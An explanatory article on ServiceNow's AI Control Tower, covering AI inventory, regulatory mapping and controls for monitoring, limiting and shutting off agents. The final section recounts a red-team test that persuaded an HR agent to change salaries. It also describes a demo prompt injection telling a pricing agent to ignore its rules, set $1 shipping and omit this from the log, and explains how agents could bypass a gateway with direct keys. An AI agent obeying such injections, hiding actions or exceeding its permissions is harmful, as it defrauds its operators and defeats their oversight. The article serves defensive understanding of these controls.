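# ServiceNow AI Control Tower: what it records, checks and controls

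## What AI Control Tower is and how it keeps track of a company's AI

AI Control Tower is a software product from the American company ServiceNow. Organisations use it to keep a register of the AI they run, assess the risks of each item, monitor how it behaves and restrict what it may do. ServiceNow launched it in May 2025 for companies that get their AI from many suppliers. Such a company might use a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic, agents that its staff built on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and AI features inside a payroll or sales system. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools and other systems, with some freedom to choose its own steps.

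ServiceNow, based in Santa Clara, California, sells cloud software that routes and records work inside large organisations. When an employee asks for a laptop or a customer complains, the software opens a record and passes it from one person or program to the next until somebody closes it. The software handles more than 100 billion workflows a year, according to ServiceNow (2026). An executive told Kovar (2026), in *ServiceNow's AI Playbook*, that the company's businesses are workflow, customer relationship management and security. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $4.106 billion, up 20.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Finance Chief Urges Companies to Set Rules for AI Use* (2026).

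AI Control Tower addresses a problem described in *The dangers of shadow AI* (Ramzipoor, 2026), which says that most companies do not know which AI agents are operating across their business, or how to stop one that goes wrong. Ramzipoor writes for ServiceNow, which makes money by selling a solution, but it is easy to see how a company could lose track. A department can subscribe to a chatbot without telling anyone, a developer can build an agent in an afternoon, and a supplier can switch on an AI feature in a routine update. None of this has to be recorded centrally, so there may be nobody who can tell the security team what is running, who owns it and who approved it.

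ServiceNow's marketing groups together three separate promises, that a company can see all its AI, that it complies with the rules, and that it can stop an agent. Each promise needs different mechanisms and different evidence. A company can have a complete list of its AI and still break the law with some of it, or pass every audit and have no way to turn any of it off. The list matters first because assessments and restrictions mostly apply to AI that is already on it.

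### History and name

ServiceNow used the phrase "AI agent control tower" in a January 2025 announcement. It launched AI Control Tower on 6 May 2025 at Knowledge 2025, its annual event for customers and partners in Las Vegas, and put it on general sale the same day. ServiceNow (2025) promised that customers could monitor and manage "every AI agent, model, and workflow" in one place, regardless of who made it. At the same event, the company introduced AI Agent Fabric, a separate communication layer that lets agents from different suppliers exchange information and hand each other tasks.

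The first version of AI Control Tower did less than ServiceNow had promised. According to the company's *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Zurich*, it catalogued models, datasets and prompts, including those of Now Assist (ServiceNow's own AI features) and of AI that customers called through a ServiceNow component. Automatic discovery of agents on outside platforms, Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, first appears in the notes for the Zurich release of September 2025. A later patch added discovery for Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

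ServiceNow expanded the product at Knowledge 2026 on 5 May 2026 and organised it into five functions. "Discover" finds and lists AI, "observe" monitors agents while they work, and "govern" covers risk assessment and compliance. "Secure" covers permissions and shutting agents off, and "measure" tracks costs and returns. The additions entered a preview programme that month, and ServiceNow expected to make them generally available in August.

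Much of the package has since reached customers. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* for the Brazil version of its platform cover usage policies that can block an agent or a model, a link that lets the product act on agents in Azure AI Foundry, and updated connectors for Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce. The sections of the notes are labeled September to November 2026. The company's online store offers the product for the Brazil version and several older ones. But ServiceNow organizes the notes by patch rather than by its May announcements, so they don't show whether every item arrived or whether the company met its August date.

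ServiceNow has also renamed the product, which is otherwise the same, to Super Intelligence Control Tower. The current product page, *Super Intelligence Control Tower*, and the introduction in the technical documentation, *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower*, use the new name throughout, but neither gives a reason for the change. The release notes and the store listing keep the old name. The change seems to date from the autumn of 2026. Gillin (2026), in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, still wrote "AI Control Tower" on 15 October, while Frontier's *ServiceNow's AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026) uses the new name in its account of an announcement of 28 October.

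### How AI gets into the inventory

The core of AI Control Tower is an inventory of AI assets. An AI asset is anything the product records as AI, such as a whole system, a model, an agent, a dataset or a prompt. Assets enter the inventory by several routes, and the route affects how much the company learns about them.

ServiceNow's own AI is easy to track because it runs on the same platform as the inventory. The software automatically copies skills, agents, models and prompts into the inventory. Skills are single AI functions, such as summarising a support ticket. According to *Explore Now Assist AI asset discovery*, the inventory includes all active skills, but only those inactive skills that the customer has built and published. When someone edits a skill, its record changes too.

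For AI on other suppliers' platforms, the customer sets up connectors that query those platforms and retrieve lists of agents, models, prompts and tools. A third route handles MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. An employee with the AI steward role registers each server through a component called AI Gateway, and the server enters the inventory only after approval.

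Staff have to add everything else, either by typing in records by hand or, if the company has programmers to spare, by writing an import. In a beginner's guide, Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, advises customers to configure the connectors first, then enter the AI they already know about, and leave risk assessments and monitoring for later stages.

### The record and its place in the CMDB

A record for an AI system has fields for who manages it, its licence and the locations it supports. A dataset's record can also include the department and the date of creation. Since a patch to the Zurich release, users can also record who uses a system, what they use it for and how it works. Each record links to related ones, so an agent's record links to those for its model and tools. ServiceNow's *AI Assets Inventory API*, the documentation for programmers querying the inventory, also lists fields for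 an asset's lifecycle phase, risk classification and assessments, which are available if the customer has activated the compliance module.

ServiceNow adds its configuration management database (CMDB) to an inventory that could mostly be kept in a spreadsheet. The CMDB is a register of an organisation's technology and of the services and people that depend on it. Many customers had one for years before they had any AI to record. Each entry is a "configuration item", such as a server, an application or a database. AI Control Tower stores AI assets as configuration items too, so they can have the same kinds of relationships. Suppose a company runs an agent that handles refunds. Its record can link down to the model it calls and the cloud account it runs in, and up to the customer-service application, the business service behind that application and the manager responsible. If the model has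 a fault, the company can look up which services may be affected and whom to contact.

Vinod Harihara1, writing on ServiceNow's site, argues that most organisations keep one record per AI product, and that this is too coarse. With only one record, a company running the same ticket-summarising agent in several environments could not pause the one in its European production system without affecting the rest, or look up where a given model is running. ServiceNow therefore keeps separate records for the product model (the kind of product), the digital asset (what the company holds) and the configuration item (what runs in a particular place). According to ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery*, the software recognises assets and configuration items by the identifier the source platform gave them, such as an Amazon Resource Name.

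An identifier of that sort shows where an agent is located, but not which business service relies on it or who approved it. Unless the company has labelled its cloud resources carefully, a person has to supply those facts. A patch labelled October 2026 makes this easier by letting users select the relevant business applications while they create an AI system's record, though a person still has to make the choice. Snyder makes the asset's owner responsible for keeping records accurate and current. If a company's CMDB was out of date before it bought AI Control Tower, its AI records will probably be linked to services that no longer exist and managers who have left.

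### From request to retirement

ServiceNow's documented procedure for an AI asset begins with a request that proposes an AI system and describes its use. The AI steward and the future owner then take the system through four phases (onboard, assess, build and test, deploy). In each phase, the software sends approval tasks to reviewers the company has named. Risk and compliance staff classify the system and record their assessments during this process. They still have to do part of this work in the older of the product's two interfaces because the redesigned one does not support impact and risk assessments. After deployment, a change request reopens the review when somebody wants to alter the asset, and an offboarding request takes it out of service.

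This order holds only if people ask for approval before they deploy. In its May 2026 release, ServiceNow described discovery as finding assets "once deployed", so any agent a connector finds is already running, and any approval comes afterwards. With ServiceNow's own AI, administrators can block certain Now Assist skills until they are approved, and the software can copy records from a customer's test environment so that review starts while developers are still building. For an agent on another provider's cloud, approval is primarily a database entry. The agent is held back only if the company's staff wait for approval or separate controls over that cloud block it.

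Assets in the inventory are "unmanaged" by default, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI assets*. An unmanaged asset has a record, but the product's functions for lifecycle, risk classification, value and security do not apply to it until a person or an automation rule marks it as managed. Assets that a user creates inside AI Control Tower start as managed, according to ServiceNow's *Enable or disable the management of an AI asset*. So the agents that nobody reported, which are presumably the ones a company most wants to examine, start with the fewest functions switched on. A customer can fix this with an automation rule, but managed assets count towards the cost of the licence. Because discovered assets may be unmanaged, their number is a poor measure of how much AI a company has under review.

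### What a connector can read

A connector logs in to another supplier's system with credentials that the customer provides. It queries the supplier's programming interface (API) for a list of the AI there and copies the results into the inventory. It can therefore read only the accounts it has credentials for, and within them only the data that those credentials permit and the supplier has chosen to expose.

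According to ServiceNow's release notes, the Anthropic connector finds agents only if the customer opts in to Anthropic's beta APIs. Finding agents in one of Microsoft's Copilot products requires preparation in Microsoft's own administration console. The GitHub connector returns organisations, code repositories and Copilot agents. In the current store listing, ServiceNow says it has fixed an Anthropic connection test that reported success when the connection had failed, duplicate entries from the agent-building tool LangGraph, and a map of agents that showed risk and ownership data belonging to a different agent. These were small bugs, but the first could have left a customer with agents missing from its inventory and a message that the connection was working.

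Reading information about an agent is also separate from controlling it. For agents on Azure AI Foundry, customers set up a connection specifically so that policies and shut-offs can take effect there. Frontier says more generally that such a product reduces coordination work only if its connectors expose meaningful controls and preserve evidence that an auditor can check.

ServiceNow has widened its coverage quickly. In May 2026 it announced 30 new integrations with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and with business applications such as SAP, Oracle and Workday. In October, Gillin reported more than 400 vendor connectors. The two figures may not count the same thing, and neither shows how much information each connector fetches. A connector that fetches little more than a product's name counts the same as one that fetches every agent with its tools and owner.

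The public claims go well beyond what these mechanisms can support. ServiceNow's product page advertises an automatic inventory "with no blind spots", and Fortune (2026), reporting from the May conference, described a product that catalogues every AI asset across an enterprise. Techzine asked whether AI Control Tower can really monitor all AI, and noted from a demonstration that it takes in detections from other companies' security tools, including Cisco's and Fortinet's. This is a sensible design, but it suggests that how much a customer sees will depend partly on which other products the customer has bought.

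### Private accounts, embedded features and agents that start agents

ServiceNow's OpenAI connector logs in with the company's own key or certificate, so it cannot detect an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot through a private account. ServiceNow sells a different kind of connector for "shadow AI", the industry's term for AI that staff use without approval. It relies on the Agent Client Collector, a ServiceNow program that runs on employees' computers. According to ServiceNow's store listing, the collector can identify the application, the user, the device and the context of the prompt, which tools that watch only network traffic cannot do. An AI steward then reviews the detection and may promote it to the CMDB. If the collector works as the company describes, it covers work laptops but not personal phones, which do not run it. It also means the employer gathers information about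 what staff type into private accounts, which is a privacy problem.

AI inside purchased software is harder to track, because the company has usually approved the software already. Vinod Harihara1 gives the example of Zoom's meeting summaries. The customer knows it has Zoom and probably has a record for it, but the summarising feature needs its own record if anyone is to assess it separately. Sindhu, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the product covers AI embedded in such services through "onboarding and discovery". Much of this coverage depends on onboarding, because a connector can detect a feature only if the supplier's API reports it. Otherwise, someone has to notice the feature and enter it. Both methods will miss a scoring model in recruitment software that the supplier has never mentioned, and the customer's best way to learn of it is to include a question in the purchasing contract.

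An agent that starts other agents is harder to inventory than either of these. The data model allows for this case, since users can associate an agentic system with its components, subsystems and tools. But discovery recognises things by the identifier that their home platform assigns, and a helper agent that exists for twenty seconds may never receive one. A connector that imports on a schedule would probably miss it anyway. The parent agent's record could therefore be correct and still leave out most of what happened. Traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent does, suit this case better. ServiceNow has begun to use them in discovery, and its Trace Collector now finds the tools that agents call. This helps only where the company can collect the traces. AI Agent Fabric is meant to make it easy for an agent to pass work to another supplier's agent, which may run in an account for which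 the company has no credentials.

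## What alignment with the EU AI Act and the NIST framework means

ServiceNow describes parts of AI Control Tower as aligned with the EU AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). "Aligned" could mean that the software contains the text of a rule, that a company has mapped its own controls to the rule, or that the company complies with it. A control is a measure a company takes to meet a rule or reduce a risk, and for which it keeps evidence.

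ServiceNow supplies the text of AI rules and the tools for mapping a company's controls to them, but it does not promise compliance. That remains the customer's responsibility, according to ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance Content Pack*, the documentation for its library of AI rules. For example, a rule might require people to oversee any AI system that ranks job applicants. A company could map a control to that rule by deciding that a recruiter will review every rejection and naming someone to confirm that this happens. The company complies only if recruiters actually read the rejected applications and are willing to overturn the ranking.

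### The EU AI Act: tiers, roles and dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, which include scoring exams, assessing credit and sorting CVs, are legal but must meet strict requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no rules for most remaining AI.

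A system can be high-risk under the Act because its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, but the provider must document why.

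A company's duties also depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses the system in its work. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. The deployer has fewer duties, mostly in Article 26.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. A company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants turns it into a high-risk system, and Article 25 then treats the company as the provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original supplier in such cases to share documentation and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A customer that builds its own agents therefore needs to determine whether it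 is a deployer or a provider before it chooses controls.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Parts of the Act that already apply stay in force, including the first eight bans and a duty to support AI literacy among staff. The law firm Steptoe notes that the transparency duties also kept their general start date of August 2026.

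One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Neither following the NIST framework nor scoring high in AI Control Tower creates that presumption.

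The amended Act also has a grace period that could exempt many deployers from the high-risk rules. If a system was on the market before those rules start, they apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model, so a private company that buys an unchanged 2026 screening system in 2028 might have none of the high-risk duties. However, suppliers update online software so often that few systems may qualify, and a buyer would need the supplier's design history to check.

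### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST AI RMF is voluntary guidance that organises work on AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers a company's policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it. The framework sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a company could find bias in a hiring system, decide the level was acceptable, and still arguably have followed the framework.

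ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI. In July 2025, Mirian, a ServiceNow employee, published a blueprint that matches functions of AI Control Tower to this standard and to the EU AI Act. Mirian lists compliance with the risk clauses of both as the outcome of running assessments in the product, but ServiceNow itself does not guarantee this. ServiceNow also does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks for its content pack, so a company seeking certification would presumably have to enter the requirements itself.

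### From a legal provision to a control

The content pack is a downloadable library for AI Risk and Compliance, the application that adds assessments and controls to AI Control Tower. According to ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance Content*, a customer picks a framework and chooses which of its citations, control objectives and risk statements to install. A citation is a single provision, such as an article of the Act. A control objective is a goal, such as ensuring that a trained person can overrule the system. The customer then sets up controls for particular AI systems, and the people responsible attest that the controls are in place and attach evidence.

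The pack covers the EU AI Act's 113 articles, but ServiceNow states that it includes no ready-made links from them to control objectives or risk statements. The NIST material is fuller, with controls to prevent and detect problems and libraries of risks such as bias and model drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change).

Other ServiceNow pages give a different impression. *Risk and compliance tab in AI Control Tower* (2026) describes each citation of the Act as "mapped to a control objective", and ServiceNow's store listing offers a predefined library of control objectives for frameworks such as the Act. The dashboard page may simply describe what a customer sees after doing the mapping. If so, the customer's own lawyers and compliance staff have the hardest job, deciding what each article requires of their company.

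The pack also covers two American state laws, California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act (SB 205). SB 53 sets transparency and safety duties for developers of frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models. These duties don't apply to a bank or retailer that only uses such a model, so an SB 53 score would be of little use to it, although the dashboard shows one by default. According to its *AI Risk and Compliance Content release notes* (2026), ServiceNow added both laws in June 2026, along with a view that shows every activated framework's citations for a single control objective. A company can use this view to count one human-review control towards several laws. This saves work, but a control that is documented but not carried out can then raise several scores at once.

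In May 2026, ServiceNow also announced "five new risk frameworks" aligned to NIST and the EU AI Act, with compliance controls "out of the box". It did not name them in the announcement or identify a set of five in its release notes for June, September or October. If the frameworks include ready-made controls for the Act, they would fill the gap in the content pack.

It has also been unclear whether the pack includes assessment templates, the questionnaires that staff fill in about a system. ServiceNow's store page for version 21.0.1 listed templates and risk assessment methodologies, but a later version of the page leaves out both. A user who had installed the pack reported in a forum post, *Missing AI Assessment Templates and Risk Methodologies*, that they could find neither. According to ServiceNow's *Assessment templates reference*, the templates come with the AI Risk and Compliance application,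 not the content pack, and stay in draft until an administrator publishes them. That probably explains why the user could not find the templates, though the post has no reply to confirm it.

### What the scores and labels measure

ServiceNow's *Exploring Risk and Compliance* (2026) defines an AI system's compliance score as a measure of how well the system meets its controls. The company using the product chooses those controls, and the score depends heavily on attestations by its own staff. Suppose the company links four controls to the Act's article on human oversight, and their owners confirm three. On a simple count, the score is 75%. If the company then drops the fourth control because nobody can meet it, the score rises to 100%, although nothing has changed for the people the system affects. ServiceNow's actual formula combines scores from related records, but it cannot count a control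 the company never created.

Outdated records can also distort the numbers. According to ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance Management release notes* (2026), in June 2026 the company fixed a fault involving retired controls and now excludes them from the dashboard's control figures. ServiceNow also offers continuous monitoring of controls, which should be harder to manipulate than an attestation when a control produces data that can be tested. Software can check whether logs exist, but checking whether a recruiter thought about them would probably be harder.

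The dashboard can also leave systems out, because its figures cover only managed assets, according to ServiceNow's *Risk & compliance tab*. ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance release notes* (2026) describe a partial change in September 2026, when unmanaged AI systems also began to get a risk classification. The software calculates it from form fields about each system's use and purpose, which may be blank for an agent that a connector found automatically.

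A compliance score could still be useful if companies with high scores broke fewer rules. In its description of the score, ServiceNow does not say whether they do. Nobody can test this yet for the Act's high-risk duties, because no company has to meet them before December 2027.

The dashboard's risk labels resemble the Act's levels but don't match them. The dashboard sorts assets into unacceptable, high, medium and low, while the Act's levels are unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. "Medium" has no counterpart in the Act. It isn't equivalent to "limited", because that level is about transparency duties, which can also apply to high-risk systems.

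The larger difference is that ServiceNow rates a system by its score on a risk assessment, using a method the customer can configure, while the Act classifies it by its use. A CV-ranking system that handles forty applications a year under close supervision might score low on a sensible questionnaire, but it would still be high-risk under the Act. A video-interview tool that claims to read candidates' emotions may fall under the ban on emotion recognition, and if it does, no controls would make it lawful. A company can configure its assessment to follow the Act's categories, but someone who knows the law has to do this and keep it up to date.

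### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for shop jobs in Spain and Poland. The software company that sells it is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. Assume that the grace period does not apply.

Under the procedure in ServiceNow's *Exploring AI Risk and Compliance* (2026), a recruitment manager submits the proposed use and the software creates an inventory record. The manager answers questions about the system's purpose, and the retailer's chosen assessment method produces a first classification. The software then copies the answers into the impact assessment, according to ServiceNow's *Combined AI Risk and Compliance release notes* (2026). This saves typing but also carries over any mistakes. If the manager writes that the system "organises applications" without mentioning that it ranks people, the assessment starts from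 the wrong description.

ServiceNow provides a questionnaire on whether the Act may apply. For a high-risk system, staff can then use templates for a "conformity assessment" and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Neither template fits this retailer's legal position very well. The Act makes the provider responsible for the conformity assessment, so the retailer can only check what its supplier tells it. For a recruitment system, the supplier assesses its own system without an outside body. The fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 is mainly for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. An ordinary retailer does not have to do one, though it might choose to.

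An analyst then decides which risks and controls apply. Customers write their own rules for turning questionnaire answers into controls. Since September 2026, the product has also used AI to suggest control objectives and risk statements from the library, and it applies the ones the reviewer accepts. After the people responsible attest to the controls, reviewers approve or reject the system. Once the system is in use, the analyst tracks problems, policy exceptions and changes in the controls.

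The functions for tasks, records, attestations and reported problems give the retailer some help with each of its main duties under the Act.

| Deployer's duty | What the software can record or prompt | What still depends on people or the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Store the instructions and assign a check | The supplier must write usable instructions, and recruiters must follow them |
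| Give oversight to trained people with authority | Record their names and training | They need the time and confidence to overrule a ranking |
| Use relevant, representative data, where the deployer controls it | Record the dataset and who checked it | Somebody must judge whether the data suit these applicants and jobs |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Open a case and send it to an analyst | Somebody must recognise unfair rankings, often with the supplier's test results |
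| Keep logs for at least six months | Remind staff and hold evidence of retention | The supplier's system must produce the logs and give access to them |
| Tell applicants that the system is in use | Prompt for a notice and store its text | Recruitment staff must put a clear notice where applicants will see it |
| Explain the system's role in a decision to a rejected applicant who asks | Log the request and assign it | The recruiter needs a real reason, and the supplier must explain the ranking |

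The retailer could finish every task in the middle column and still treat its applicants badly. A recruiter with two hundred applications to clear by Friday will probably accept the ranking, and their attestation on human oversight will look the same as a careful colleague's. To detect this, someone would have to read a sample of rejected applications without seeing the ranking, then compare their judgments with it. A company can schedule this check as a control in ServiceNow's software, but it has to think of the check and pay for the work.

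### Keeping up with changes in the law

ServiceNow aims to provide software updates for major new regulations within 12 to 18 months of publication, and for minor changes to laws it already supports within 12 months. It says content-only updates, such as a revised legal text, generally come faster. The EU published its amendments on 24 July 2026, so an update that took the full 18 months would arrive on 24 January 2028, about seven weeks after the rules for hiring systems begin to apply. The new dates and wording probably need only a content update, so the missing standards are a bigger worry. If a standard comes out in mid-2027 and needs new software functions, ServiceNow could meet its target and still deliver them after the hiring rules begin to apply.

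ServiceNow added Colorado's SB 205 to the pack in June 2026, but the governor had already signed its repeal on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old law never took effect. Its replacement, SB 189, should apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. That is less than eight months after the signing, much less than ServiceNow's target for major changes. The state's attorney general also has until 1 January to adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, so companies may see the details very late.

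*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes a shift from substantive duties focused on discrimination to transparency about automated decisions. The new law still covers employment, but it removes the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, among other requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth, it also drops a presumption of compliance for companies that follow a framework such as NIST's, so alignment with NIST no longer offers a direct legal benefit that it would have brought in Colorado. An employer there that relied only on ServiceNow's SB 205 material would prepare impact assessments that are no longer required and could miss the disclosures required by the new law.

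## Monitoring agents, limiting what they may do and shutting them off

An agent that a company has listed and fully assessed can still pay a refund to the wrong person. AI Control Tower has functions for monitoring running agents, restricting them in advance and stopping them. ServiceNow tends to sell these functions as a single capability, but each needs a different kind of access to the agent.

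The software can observe an agent only if the platform that runs the agent produces and shares records of its activity. To restrict the agent, the software needs control over the agent's permissions or over a checkpoint that its requests must pass through. To stop it, the software has to cancel the credentials the agent logs in with or control the environment where it runs. A company could easily have only the records, which would let it examine every bad refund an agent issued but not prevent more.

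### Tracing an agent's work

The tracing technology comes from Traceloop, which ServiceNow acquired shortly before expanding AI Control Tower in May 2026. For each task, a trace records the instructions the agent received, the tools it called and the answers it got. Suppose an agent refunds the same customer twice. The payment records show two refunds, while a trace may also show that the payment system was slow to reply and the agent tried again. The company using the agent then knows to fix the retry rather than the agent's instructions.

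How much a trace contains depends on where the agent runs. Techzine (2026) reported in May that the big cloud providers had all adopted OpenTelemetry, an open standard for activity records, on their agent platforms. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry produce detailed records by default, while customers of Google's platform have to switch them on. If a company runs an agent on its own servers, its programmers probably have to change the agent's code before it produces these records. Suppliers of business applications were further behind. SAP had promised OpenTelemetry support during 2026 without saying how detailed it would be, and Workday's own records covered much less than the cloud providers'.

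SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that ServiceNow also uses the traces to check whether an agent's results drift from what the company intended. This only works if someone writes down the intention precisely enough to compare it with the results, which is easy for a spending limit and much harder for "treat customers fairly". Traces can also include prompts, and therefore whatever customers typed, so the company has to protect the traces as carefully as the original data.

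ServiceNow says the traces let teams see "how agents reason", but the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Permissions and the salary test

ServiceNow completed its purchase of Veza, an identity security company, on 2 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts six autonomous security products built on Armis and Veza* (2026). Veza's main product, the Access Graph, maps which people, programs and agents can get into which systems, and whether they can create, read, update or delete data there. It covers more than 30 billion permissions.

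A company needs such a map because its official list of roles can be misleading. ServiceNow's *Strengthen least privilege controls for AI identities* (2026) distinguishes between assigned roles and the access they actually give. For example, an administrator might put an agent in a group called "HR support" without noticing that this group belongs to a larger one that can edit the payroll. The agent could then change anyone's pay, even though its role looks harmless.

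ServiceNow uses the map to apply least privilege, the principle that a user or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. In August 2026 it added a product that controls agents' access regardless of who supplied the agent or its model. Another new product replaces keys, removes accounts and revokes permissions, whereas earlier tools only scored the risk. John Aisien, who runs the company's security and risk business, told Techzine that "zero permissions" would become a foundation of security for agents. This presumably means an agent starts with no access and receives it only for a particular task.

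In 2025 ServiceNow's security team showed why permissions matter by persuading one of the company's own agents, built for routine HR requests, to change employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to alter pay, but it had access to a function that could, and nothing outside the model prevented it from using that function. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) summarises an interview with Analytics India Magazine in which chief technology officer Pat Casey described the test.

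Removing the agent's permission to write to the salary database would have prevented the change, however persuasive the request. An agent that answers questions about holiday entitlement needs to read leave balances but has no reason to change salary records. Better tracing would only have recorded the agent using a permission it had, which might not have set off an alert.

But least privilege does much less for an agent whose job is to change salaries. An agent that enters annual pay rises needs write access, so the same trick might work on it. According to Cross, Casey advises having a person approve high-risk actions before they happen. The agent drafts the change and puts it in a queue. This is safer but saves less time, and it works only if the approver reads what is in the queue. The human oversight required by the EU AI Act has the same problem.

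### The AI Gateway

Permissions belong to the systems an agent uses. ServiceNow also sells the AI Gateway, which checks requests that agents send to those systems under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under this standard, an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", and describes what details each one needs. The agent picks a tool and sends a request with those details, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

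The gateway sits between the agent and the server, so a company can log each request and apply controls to it in real time. The gateway can inspect only MCP requests that pass through it, and agents can do the same work in other ways, so ServiceNow's claim that this gives "full visibility across any third-party AI system" is too strong.

King and Mendis (2026), in *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, describe, for example, an agent their company built to help IT staff maintain ServiceNow and other business software. In early 2025 the agent operated the software through a web browser, roughly as a person would. A later version used MCP to connect directly to the software's programming interfaces. Both versions were meant to do the same sort of work, but the browser version would have sent no MCP requests for a gateway to check.

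A developer can also bypass the gateway by writing an agent that calls a supplier's API directly with a key. A company can prevent this by keeping the keys in the gateway and not giving them to agents, so that direct requests fail. This takes some work for each system, and developers can still use any keys they already have on their laptops.

### AI Passport and the $40 refund

In October 2026 ServiceNow announced AI Passport, a digital credential that identifies an agent and records who is responsible for it, which systems it may enter and what it may do there. AI Control Tower issues and cryptographically signs each passport so that other systems can confirm nobody has altered it. The limits come from the company's policies, its approvals and the CMDB. ServiceNow says the specifications are open, so other companies' products can also issue and check passports.

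For a demonstration, ServiceNow took another supplier's customer service agent, allowed it to pay refunds below $25 and disabled unrelated functions. Gillin reports that an $18 refund went through automatically. A $40 request failed while the agent was running because it exceeded the threshold for human review.

The passport can't enforce the limit by itself, since it only records it. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund and the agent agrees, then sends the order number and amount to the refund tool. Before any money moves, some component has to check that the passport is genuine, read the limit, compare it with the amount and refuse the request. That component could be the payment system, a gateway in front of it or the environment in which the agent runs. It can't be the agent's own model, because a customer who can persuade the model to grant a $40 refund can probably persuade it to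 ignore the limit too.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, is the launch partner because it supplies an environment of this kind. Its OpenShell software runs agents in a sandbox, a closed-off space with its own rules. According to Nvidia, a company can use OpenShell to define what an agent can see, which tools it can use and how to contain each action. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes OpenShell as part of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which also offers optional monitoring in the hardware. OpenShell can block a forbidden action by an agent running inside it, regardless of the model's output. An agent that runs elsewhere needs another component to read and enforce the passport.

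Nenshad Bardoliwalla, who leads AI products at ServiceNow, said that without such a baseline "every guardrail is just advisory". The same is true of a passport that nobody checks. If the refund agent has an old key to the payment provider, and the provider doesn't check passports, the $40 refund goes through. ServiceNow staged the demonstration itself, with a single agent and a limit that is easy to express as a number. It shows that the mechanism can work when all the parts are in place, but a customer would have to set them up for each system where an agent can spend money.

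### Pausing an agent and shutting it off

"Kill switch" is ServiceNow's term for shutting off an agent that exceeds its permissions. At the May conference, Amit Zavery, the company's president and chief product officer, demonstrated it with a simulated prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads. The instruction told a pricing agent to ignore the pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. AI Control Tower raised an alert and Zavery pressed a button. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, the software revoked the agent's permissions, traced the agent's actions in every system it had touched and opened a top-priority security incident.

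An instruction to ignore all the rules and hide the evidence is obviously suspicious. An attacker who asked for a 12% discount and gave a plausible story about a late delivery would be much harder to detect.

By the autumn, ServiceNow was describing a way to restrict agents gradually instead of only shutting them off. Bardoliwalla compared it to a dimmer. Gillin lists four responses, and the last column of the table gives the likely gaps in each.

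| Response | What the company does | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Revokes the agent's session tokens, the temporary passes it received when it logged in | The agent may log in again unless something blocks it, and some systems accept a token until it expires |
| Restrict | Limits the agent to approved tools and connections | The agent can still misuse anything on the approved list |
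| Deactivate | Revokes the agent's credentials | Any other key the agent holds continues to work |
| Restore | Returns the agent's access and records an explanation | The fault may come back if nobody has found its cause |

None of the first three necessarily ends the program. An agent without permissions keeps running until it fails, and it may fail halfway through a job. If it has cancelled a customer's order but not yet paid the refund, somebody has to find that order and pay the refund. The trace should help if the company collected one.

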